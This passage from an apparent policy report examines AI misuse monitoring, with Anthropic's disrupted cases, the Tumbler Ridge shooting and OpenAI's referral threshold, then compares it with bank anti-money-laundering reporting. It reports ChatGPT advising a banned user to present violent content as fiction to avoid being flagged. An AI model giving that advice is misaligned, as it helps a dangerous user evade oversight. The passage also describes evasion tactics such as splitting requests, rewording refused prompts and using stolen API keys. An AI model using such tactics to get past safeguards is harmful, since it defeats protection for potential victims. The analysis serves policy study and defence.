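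2. *Grouping.* A plotter can split a project into pieces that each look harmless. Some monitors therefore remember earlier requests and judge them together, and investigators look for links between accounts, such as a shared internet connection.
3. *Human review.* Employees read what the software has flagged. At Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, investigators establish what the user was doing, by what methods and, where the evidence allows, who the user is, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains.
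4. *Account action.* Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, lists warnings, reduced access and bans.
5. *Referral.* OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it may share account data with the police if it identifies a credible threat, as Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when given less to read, presumably because the few lines that matter are harder to spot in a long conversation. Their remedy is to extract the relevant passages in one step and judge them in another.

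Monitoring is one of five safeguards that GovAI lists in its August 2026 report on extreme misuse. Developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model to behave safely, test it before release, and control who gets access. Monitoring therefore only has to catch what the other four let through. When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer also learns what to screen for.

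Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this monitoring works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the field as "nascent", and Clifford concludes that no available method is wholly reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Most public evidence consists of cases that the companies choose to describe.

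### What Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed set of cases so far, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved building surveillance tools for governments. The only misuse that involved Anthropic's most powerful model classes, Fable and Mythos, was one case of copying Claude's abilities.

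In the cyber cases, Claude often did much of the attacking itself. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods match those of a known state espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer recognised it. The group also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

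Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters collective stole data and demanded money to keep it private. In one attack, they started with a single stolen access token and had full control of a company's cloud systems about three hours later. A lone French-speaking activist broke into the systems of European political organisations and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

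In these cases, Anthropic banned the accounts only after the attackers had taken the data. The activist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use an AI model, and so looked like the keys' owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. If the attackers had been trying to shut down hospitals or a power grid, a ban after three weeks would probably have come too late.

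The five biological cases are harder to interpret. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The research could have led to treatments or to weapons, and several of the scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Changing how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Blocked every request for help with the grant application |
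| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models, but the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed it, and Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venoms, with software to optimise them | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigning several toxins | Largely allowed it |

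The chikungunya case is the best evidence that monitoring a single request can expose a larger operation. One blocked request prompted an investigation, which uncovered a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid its traffic from Anthropic. But the platform's developer returned within days of being banned, and had designed the platform to route requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

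Anthropic built its biological classifier to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of potentially catastrophic effect, so it didn't block the venom and toxin projects, in which experts were working on new compounds. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer intent in such work, because the same request could come from someone developing a painkiller or a poison.

Splitting work into pieces can also still get it past safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work across later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles did the same and got some requests through.

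### Why the cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the share of all plotters who are caught, but Anthropic can count only the ones it caught. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts would represent a detection rate of 92 per cent if 900 accounts were misusing Claude in that way, or 1 per cent if 83,200 were, and Anthropic cannot tell from the bans alone which rate is closer to the truth.

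The September cases are even less suitable for estimating a rate because Anthropic selected them as "the most notable and novel" activity it had found. They leave out the cleverest plotters, whom nobody caught, and probably many easy successes too, since an account that the company closes on its first day leaves little to write about. This selection may partly explain why Anthropic seems to act late in most cases.

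There are better ways to estimate the rate at which monitoring catches misuse. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe having testers try to evade the safeguards, measuring how much effort it takes, and using the result in a model of how far the safeguards reduce the risk. A company could also check its monitor against independent sources. If police and rival companies named 50 abusive accounts, and the monitor had already flagged 20 of them, it would seem to catch about 40 per cent. That estimate would be too high if the outsiders tend to find the same careless users as the monitor does.

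Neither method is perfect, because paid testers may not behave like terrorists, but either would be more informative than a list of successes.

### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest public example of a monitor flagging a future killer is the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Canada. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and killed herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

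OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for telling the police.

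The software had flagged extensive activity describing gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to notify the police. Some of the safety staff wanted to, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold, according to Mother Jones (2026), which drew on reporting that began with the Wall Street Journal.

Van Rootselaar then opened another account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the killer's name became public. The company then gave it to the police.

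Mark Follman of Mother Jones later reviewed large parts of both accounts, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises what he found. When Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, it explained why the system had flagged her and reportedly advised her to present violent content as fiction or as a hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got around this by repeating or slightly rewording them. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier shootings. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the new account.

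By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had changed its referral rule. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says that under the new rule OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promises a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

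JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest, announced in March 2026, will examine the role of AI. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Witnesses to the shooting brought 30 new lawsuits around the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court on 21 September, alleging that a warning to the police could have prevented the attack. It wants damages for its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew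 of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it remains committed to working with governments and the police.

Monitoring can prevent an attack only if all four links hold. Coverage held throughout, because both accounts were on OpenAI's own servers. Detection worked in June 2025, when the software flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations. **Judgement failed** when people looked at a real threat and decided it was not serious enough to report, so nobody with the power to stop her heard of the conversations in time. OpenAI hasn't said whether the software missed the signs on her new account or people failed to act on them.

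The ban may even have made matters worse. It showed Van Rootselaar that somebody had noticed, and according to Follman it led her to learn how to avoid detection. Closing an account does little to stop someone who can open another in minutes, though it can work against someone who depends on that account.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police would have received a file of violent conversations eight months before the attack, and might have had no legal grounds to do more than visit.

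### Should companies tell the police sooner?

One argument for a lower threshold is that the old one required information users rarely give, since people planning violence have no reason to tell a chatbot where and when they will attack. Requiring an "imminent" threat also works poorly for mass harm, which can take months or years to prepare. In the Aum Shinrikyo case, 124 days of warning was not enough.

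Another argument is that the police may know things that the company doesn't. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in San Francisco may look different to an officer who knows that the user owns guns or has threatened a classmate.

The size of the possible harm matters as well. Roughly, a referral is worth making if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the user will otherwise attack, *s* is the chance that the police would prevent it, *L* is the harm the attack would do, and *c* is the cost of the referral, including the harm to an innocent user. If an attack would kill a million people instead of eight, *p* can be 125,000 times smaller and the referral is still worthwhile.

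Taken literally, this would justify reporting almost anyone who asks about viruses, which is a good reason to doubt it. The harm done by referrals grows with their number. Novelists, gamers, historians and people in distress all write about violence, and sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis can be dangerous for that person. People who fear being reported may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts, or move to a model that nobody monitors. Weak reports can also make strong ones harder to find, as banks have shown by sending the police far more reports than the police use.

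OpenAI's new rule seems a reasonable compromise, because it relaxes the test only for cases that a person has already reviewed. Telling the police is easy to defend when trained reviewers have read months of someone's conversations and are alarmed, as some were in June 2025, but much harder when the only evidence is a flag from a classifier.

### A million false flags

The trouble with relying on a classifier's flag is that plotters are extremely rare. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning mass harm. The base rate, meaning the share of users who are plotters, is one in 10 million. A monitor catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. (These figures are invented, and the monitor is probably better than any real one.) Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged user is a plotter:

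P(plotter | flag) = P(flag | plotter) × P(plotter) ÷ P(flag)

The numerator is 0.99 × 0.0000001. The denominator is the chance that the monitor flags a randomly chosen user, rightly or wrongly, which is almost exactly 0.001. The result is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that everyone with a flag goes through another check that is just as accurate:

| | Plotters | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
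| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged once | 99 | about 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | about 98 | about 1,000 |

After both checks, about one flagged user in 11 is a plotter, which would be a good lead for any police force.

This works only if the two checks make independent errors, meaning that an innocent user flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent users to fail the second. In practice, if one classifier wrongly flags a novelist's realistic poisoning scene, another that reads the same text probably will too, and a tired human reviewer might as well. If 10 per cent of the million falsely flagged users were like the novelist and always failed the second check, about 101,000 innocent people would remain flagged instead of 1,000, and only about one in 1,000 of the users still flagged would be a plotter.

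A check needs different evidence if its errors are to be more independent of other checks' errors. That evidence might include who the user is, what else they have asked, or whether they have bought laboratory equipment. This creates pressure to collect more information about users. For example, the simplest way to clear the novelist is to confirm her profession, which requires looking into her life.

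False flags take much less work to handle at some stages than at others. If company employees spend 15 minutes on each of the million flags, they need 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people at 1,800 hours each. A large AI company can easily afford that, although a stranger would read the conversations of a million innocent users. If the company instead sent every flag to the police, and each took 10 hours to investigate, the work would occupy about 5,600 officers full-time for a year, compared with six if two independent checks filtered the flags first.

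The 0.1 per cent error rate also has to apply to each user over the whole period, which is much harder to achieve than 0.1 per cent per message. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of messages at random, it will flag about 63 per cent of innocent users at least once. To flag only 0.1 per cent of them, it could wrongly flag only about one message in a million.

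Extra checks also let more plotters through. With both checks, each plotter has about a 2 per cent chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 87 per cent, compared with 63 per cent with one check.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If Bostrom's guess were right and one person in a million wanted mass destruction, the billion users would include 1,000 such people, and after a single check about one flagged user in 1,000 would be one of them. Monitoring is weakest against the rare plots that would do the most damage. It should do better against common crimes such as fraud, where many more of the flagged users are guilty.

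### Checking who the user is

Letting fewer people use the most dangerous abilities can improve these odds. Suppose a company offers advanced virology help only to 100,000 scientists whose identity and workplace it has verified, and 10 of the 100 plotters gain access. The same monitor would flag about 10 plotters and 100 innocent scientists, so one flag in 11 would be correct after a single check. The other 90 plotters would have to work without the advanced help.

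*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks deter plotters and make bans last. A banned user must get past the check again before making another attempt. Without a check, the user can open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did.

Her case suggests that identity checks would work fairly well against individuals acting alone. OpenAI found her new account once it knew her name, so a reliable name check at sign-up might have revealed that she was a banned user. Reviewers would then have had another chance to alert the police, though the check itself would not have done so.

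Organised groups are much harder to keep out with identity checks. Anthropic describes a criminal operation that mass-produced verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces by automating the checks. It also lured people to imitation verification pages that passed their details to the real service, and took over the session once the victim had completed the genuine check. Someone with a stolen API key avoids the check, because the key's owner has already passed any that was required.

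Resellers create another gap. The account that produced the poxvirus grant application belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so verifying the account holder would have revealed nothing about the person who made the request. Cloud providers have the same problem with customers who sublet the chips they rent. Some business customers also use services that keep no record of their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used one to hide what its users were asking.

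Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted-access programmes, which admit only vetted users, are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. It wants to combine them with classifiers for the most dangerous content and enough stored data to detect misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also ranks access control as the most important layer, because it determines whether anyone can enforce the others. Access control is especially important for models trained on biological data such as DNA sequences, because unlike chatbots, they can't detect a user's intent or refuse a request.

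A more basic objection is that confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and might well have passed a check of qualifications alone. Trusted access would keep out most novices, whom an AI model helps most. It would do much less to stop an expert in a respectable laboratory, or a government programme that can give its scientists any credentials they need.

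Checks also have drawbacks for honest users. They end anonymous use, create stores of identity documents that hackers will want, and exclude people who lack the right papers or work outside large institutions. Those drawbacks are easier to justify for a small set of dangerous abilities than for a chatbot that people use to plan meals or discuss their health.

### Models that nobody monitors

These measures only work if the plotter uses a model on somebody else's server, because someone running an open-weight model at home has no account to ban. CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out that people can also train such a model further to get around its built-in safeguards. It proposes releasing a model openly only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage its risks, which would help with future models but not those already in circulation.

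If 30 of the 100 plotters used open-weight models, a monitor that caught 99 per cent of the rest would catch 69. The 30 would probably include the most careful plotters. Some users already combine models. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese researcher designing software to suppress air defences used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network.

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. A provider that monitors its newest model therefore protects people from misuse of that model's new abilities for perhaps a year, until someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities. The delay is useful if governments spend it preparing vaccines or repairing software.

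Copying may shorten the delay. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. Anthropic also found that such a model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

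Once open-weight models can do something dangerous, providers can catch only the plotters who don't know they are being watched or don't care. Van Rootselaar, for example, went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her.

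## What has financial surveillance achieved?

Banks have monitored their customers on behalf of governments for more than half a century. This is probably the longest-running large example of private companies monitoring customers for a state, and the know-your-customer checks proposed for cloud and AI companies come from finance.

The model began with the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which, despite its name, limits secrecy. Congress had heard that powerful people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get around American law, so it made banks keep records of accounts and transactions. Under a 1972 regulation, a bank must also file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. The banking industry and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the act, but the Supreme Court upheld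 it.

*Anti-Money Laundering*, by Judge and Kashyap, describes the later history as a "largely one-way ratchet". Congress made money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money) a federal crime in 1986, during the war on drugs. In 1992 it authorised suspicious activity reports (SARs), which institutions file when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it extended the system to terrorist financing and imposed customer checks that banks had long resisted.

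The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, spread the model abroad. It sets standards, assesses how well each country meets them, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) explains that a listed country can find it harder and more expensive to get foreign banks to handle its payments, which is a strong reason to comply. Almost every country now requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and many have extended the duty to accountants, lawyers, estate agents and car dealers.

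### From the bank to an investigator

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $7,000 in cash in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon. Neither deposit is above the $10,000 reporting limit, but the bank has to add them together, and its software raises an alert. An employee checks the identity of the person who brought the cash, fills in a currency transaction report (CTR), which has 57 fields, and sends it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank has to file the CTR even if it doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

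Suppose the owner then starts depositing $9,500 every few days. That looks like structuring, the crime of splitting up transactions to avoid a CTR. If the bank finds no innocent explanation, it files a SAR describing the deposits. The law forbids the bank from telling the owner about the report.

Both reports go into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A review team might pick out the SAR. According to the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, such teams meet regularly to read reports and pass leads to the right agency, and its criminal investigators lead or take part in them in 94 federal judicial districts. More often, the reports stay in the database until an investigator has some other reason to look into the owner and searches for the name.

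### How many reports anyone opens

American institutions, businesses and individuals filed about 28.7 million reports in fiscal year 2025:

| Report | Number filed |
|---|---|
| CTRs | 21.5 million |
| SARs | 4.8 million |
| Foreign accounts, reported by their holders | 1.8 million |
| Cash payments above $10,000 to other businesses | 420,400 |
| Cash and similar instruments carried or sent across the border | 132,400 |

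Investigators open few of the CTRs. Institutions filed roughly 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems. Across the portal and these systems, agencies accessed less than 3 per cent of the 167 million in 2023 alone.

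The share of reports that anyone has ever opened is probably somewhat higher than 5.4 per cent, because nobody has a ten-year count of reports opened through the agencies' own systems. But an opened report was not necessarily read, since a portal user can download 5,000 at once.

A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, because investigators can't know in advance which records they will need. A better test is whether they could manage without the reports. GAO surveyed agencies with direct access, and 60 per cent replied. An estimated 91 per cent called CTRs important to their cases, but 90 per cent could have used SARs instead, and 64 per cent could have done so with similar efficiency.

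Many currency transaction reports (CTRs) could therefore probably be eliminated. The $10,000 limit has never risen with inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent a year. Law enforcement officials have two good arguments against raising the limit. First, it pushes criminals into structuring, or splitting up transactions to stay below the limit, which banks can detect. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances a year from 2019 to 2023. Second, many useful reports are for small amounts. In 46 per cent of the investigations that the IRS opened in 2025, the main subject had a CTR for less than $20,000.

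### 89 per cent or 12 per cent?

The IRS and its critics use the same data to reach opposite conclusions. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* presents the reports as critical to its criminal investigations. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that they hardly start any. The two are counting different things:

| IRS criminal investigations, fiscal 2025 | Share |
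|---|---|
| Investigators searched the database | 94% |
| The main subject had at least one report | 88.6% |
| The investigation began with a report | 11.7% |
| … with a SAR | about 10.4% |
| … with a CTR | about 1.1% |

Anthony had no total for 2025, so he averaged earlier years and assumed 2,631 investigations. If 11.7 per cent of those began with a report of any kind, the number would be about 308. Anthony gives 275 and presents it as covering all reports, but it matches the number that began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). Correcting this makes little difference to his argument.

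The ratio of 28.7 million reports to 308 investigations, about 93,000 to one, overstates the waste because the IRS is only one of the agencies that use the database, and the others don't publish how many of their cases began with a report. The FBI says it arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in 2025, but that could include anything from cases that a report started to cases where somebody later looked up an address in one. A single case can also draw on hundreds of reports. The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards involved 16,172 reports in total.

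The 88.6 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because many people whom the IRS investigates run businesses that handle a lot of cash, so they would often have CTRs even if they were honest. To show that the reports matter, the IRS would need to compare its suspects with similar people who are not under investigation. The 98 per cent conviction rate it gives for cases with reports is hard to interpret too, because it gives no rate for cases without them.

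The 11.7 per cent is more relevant to preventing a catastrophe, because an investigator can't look up a plotter nobody has identified. That share is also falling. Accounting Today's *IRS turns to bank data to investigate tax criminals* put it at 15.8 per cent in fiscal 2022. Over the same period, the share of investigations whose main subject had a report rose from 84.2 to 88.6 per cent. Investigators seem to be using the database more to look up people they already suspect and less to find new suspects.

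Anthony concludes that if the reports mostly help after the police have noticed a crime, the police should get a warrant instead. Getting a warrant would be slower. In GAO's survey, 91 per cent of agencies could have used bank records instead of CTRs, but only 51 per cent could have done so with similar efficiency. The police would also need to know which bank to ask. An existing programme partly solves this by letting agencies send the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering to thousands of institutions at once. In fiscal 2025, agencies asked about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses.

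### How much criminal money does it stop?

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020), the most quoted assessment of the whole system, estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent. It puts the compliance costs for banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion, about a hundred times the amount intercepted. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) reproduces these figures.

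An older estimate from the United Nations is similar. The UN estimated that about $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 per cent of world GDP, was laundered in 2009, and found that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of it (UN News, 2011). Judge and Kashyap give the UN's rate as 0.2 per cent. The highest estimate they found was 1.1 per cent, from a 2016 Europol report.

These percentages depend on totals that nobody can observe. If authorities seized 0.2 per cent of $1.6 trillion, they seized $3.2 billion, close to Pol's $3 billion. His rate is half the UN's because he divides by a total nearly twice as large. The totals also measure different things, since criminals spend some of their income without laundering it. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive.

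More importantly, a seizure rate doesn't measure deterrence, and a system that deterred all crime would seize nothing. If criminals would make $4 trillion a year without the system and $3 trillion with it, the system would prevent $1 trillion worth of crime a year, but the seizure rate would still be 0.1 per cent.

Seizing money is also only one of the system's aims. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda 2018) reports that European policymakers and prosecutors, when asked what the policy is for, gave answers that went well beyond reducing money laundering. A report that helps to convict a trafficker is useful even if the money is gone. The system's $300 billion of costs should therefore be compared with the harm from the crimes it prevents, which nobody has measured, rather than with the $3 billion seized.

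The costs are uncertain too. A widely cited figure of $274 billion worldwide for 2022 comes from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. GAO, which has no such commercial interest, estimated direct costs at 11 American banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). They came to about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1 per cent at each of the three largest, but 11 banks can't represent the whole industry.

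Financial surveillance rarely takes away the profits of crime, whatever else it does. Even if the true recovery rate were ten times Pol's estimate, criminals would still keep 99 per cent of their money.

### The case for the system

Judge and Kashyap agree that the system performs "abysmally" on seizures, but they consider it obviously better than having no rules. GAO's 2020 survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies found that more than 72 per cent had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments could use the banks' existing checks to enforce sanctions, and by March 2023 a group of allied countries had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets. This use was valuable, but nobody had it in mind in 1970, which shows how easily such a system takes on new purposes.

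They go further and say there is "no doubt" that the system makes a difference in deterring crime, which seems too strong. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) find evidence that the system helps enforce laws against criminal enterprises, but none that laundering has declined or become harder or more expensive. If the system deterred much crime, one would expect laundering at least to cost more. In Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Reuter calls the results of the global effort "somewhere between disappointing and wretched."

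FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, a small part of the system, has a much better record. It helps victims of online fraud whose money has just left the country. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million, about half. It has an advantage over the rest of the system because somebody has already noticed the crime and the victim knows where the money went first.

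### Why banks report too much

American institutions filed just over 60,000 SARs in 1996 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, about 80 times as many. Some of the growth comes from new kinds of business that have to file, and some may reflect more fraud or better software. But banks also have a strong incentive to file reports that they don't believe in. A bank that looks only at its own interest will file if

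*p* × *F* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it would later be punished for staying silent, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the cost of filing. With a $10 million fine and a $500 filing cost, a report is worth filing if *p* is more than one in 20,000. (These amounts are invented.) If the fine rises to $100 million, it is worth filing at one in 200,000. The harm to an innocent customer does not enter the calculation, and neither does the investigator's time.

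The economist Előd Takáts modelled this in 2011 and called the result "crying wolf". In his model, higher fines lead banks to file more reports, each less useful, until the authorities can't find the good ones. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) reports that compliance officers at several banks call such filings "defensive reports" or "cover-my-ass reports". Banks have the same incentive with CTRs. They may exempt some low-risk customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do, because an exemption takes more work and carries more legal risk than filing.

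Jensen and colleagues also tested whether more reports bring more convictions, using data from EU countries on reports filed from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. They first found that convictions rose less than proportionally with reports, following a power law with an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, doubling the reports would raise convictions by about 41 per cent. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they compared each country with itself over time and removed the trend that all the countries shared.

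Extra reports may still help. Countries averaged only about one money-laundering conviction a year per 100,000 people, so a modest effect would be easy to miss, and the study leaves out convictions for drugs or fraud in which a report may have helped. But the finding means regulators have little basis for treating a rising number of reports as success, as international evaluations do.

Banks can file many reports and still seriously neglect monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*, the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years while its programme looked adequate on paper. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks more on results and punishing only serious or systemic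 failures, which would give banks less reason to file reports just to protect themselves from penalties.

To write better reports, banks would need to know which of their past ones were useful, but they seldom find out. In GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), banks said they wanted more updates on priority threats and more advice on writing SARs. The government often doesn't know which reports helped either. Only an estimated 13 per cent of the agencies in GAO's CTR survey track how they use CTRs, and there are no government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations. The Justice Department was building a database that might have provided such data, but in July 2025 it began closing the task-force organisation responsible. FinCEN relies partly on user surveys, whose response rates were between 2 and 10 per cent from 2018 to 2022.

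### Customers without accounts

A bank can also protect itself by closing the accounts of the kinds of customer that look risky. IEA's *Debanked* (2024), from a British free-market think tank, explains that banks do this even though most such customers are innocent, because finding out whether a particular one is a criminal would cost more than the account is worth.

If an account earns a bank $200 a year and a proper check costs $1,000, the bank loses money by being fair. The customers most likely to lose their accounts are therefore those who are unusual and not very profitable, such as small charities working abroad or people who send money to poor countries. Levi notes that the IMF and World Bank both regard these closures as a concern. The closures may also weaken monitoring, because a customer with no bank account has to use cash or less careful firms. (Governments have also cut off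 customers for political reasons, but that is a different problem from banks avoiding expense.)

### The ownership register

For decades, banks scrutinized individual customers, but the United States let companies hide their owners. A criminal could open an account in the name of a shell company, and an investigator who found the account might learn only the company's name. In 2016 FATF identified this as a major gap in American rules.

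Congress tried to close the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which requires many companies to tell FinCEN who owns or controls them. FinCEN began collecting the information in early 2024 and gave six law enforcement agencies access. In March 2025, it exempted all American companies and persons. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), the exemption covers about 99 per cent of the entities that previously had to report.

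Searches of the register had already fallen sharply in October 2024, so the exemption can't have caused the initial drop. FinCEN also blames lawsuits and changes to the programme. But searches generally stayed low through March 2026, and three of the six agencies left. The register is missing nearly every American company, so investigators have little reason to search it.

Egan and Heim's KYC scheme for compute relies on government registers to check what customers say about their owners. Without a useful register, cloud providers could easily miss that several shell companies splitting a training run have the same owner.

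### What carries over to AI

The incentive to over-report would probably carry over in full to AI companies. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer, while a user whom a company wrongly reports may never find out. If courts and regulators punish only missed reports, AI companies will send the police many weak ones. Companies also need to hear which referrals were useful, because otherwise they cannot improve their classifiers or train their reviewers.

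Fixed thresholds also work less well over time. Inflation has made the $10,000 threshold cover more ordinary transactions. A fixed compute threshold could likewise cover more ordinary training runs as investment grows, while missing dangerous ones as better algorithms reduce the compute they need.

Customers who want to avoid monitoring can move to the least careful supplier, so regulators have to enforce the rules there too. FinCEN announced in 2013 that its rules applied to cryptocurrencies but took little action for years. In November 2023, it and other authorities finally reached a $3.4 billion settlement with Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange that had let money flow to terrorists and cybercriminals. People seeking unmonitored compute could similarly turn to small cloud companies and resellers of AI access.

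AI monitoring would have some advantages over financial surveillance. About 335,000 institutions and other filers report to FinCEN, whereas a few companies supply most of the compute for large training runs. If those companies received 2,000 large orders a year, 50 officials working 1,800 hours each could spend 45 hours on every order. Spending that long on each of last year's suspicious activity reports would take 120,000 people. But with so few suppliers, a legitimate start-up turned away by three of them may have nowhere else to buy compute.

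Chatbot monitoring is more like bank monitoring, since both involve vast numbers of users and false alarms. AI companies have one advantage over banks because they can read what a user is asking for, while a bank sees mainly names and amounts.

The crimes differ even more than the industries do. Launderers usually have to keep moving money. If each transaction has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing them, 100 transactions give about a 63 per cent chance. Someone planning a single attack may make only a few revealing purchases. A report can help convict a launderer years later, but it can prevent an attack only if investigators use it in time. In 2025, 15.1 per cent of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to SARs or CTRs, compared with 47.6 per cent in its programme against organised crime and drugs, which suggests that bank reports help less with terrorism.

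On the other hand, a single success could justify enormous spending. Anthony cites an estimate that American institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance, which would be $5.9 trillion over a century at constant prices. If the spending prevented one attack that would have killed a million people, it would cost $5.9 million per life saved, which is less than American regulators commonly accept for safety rules. But this assumes that the monitoring would find the plotters before anyone had their names. Fewer than one in eight of the IRS's criminal investigations in 2025 started with bank reports.

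## Does reducing cash expose hidden activity?

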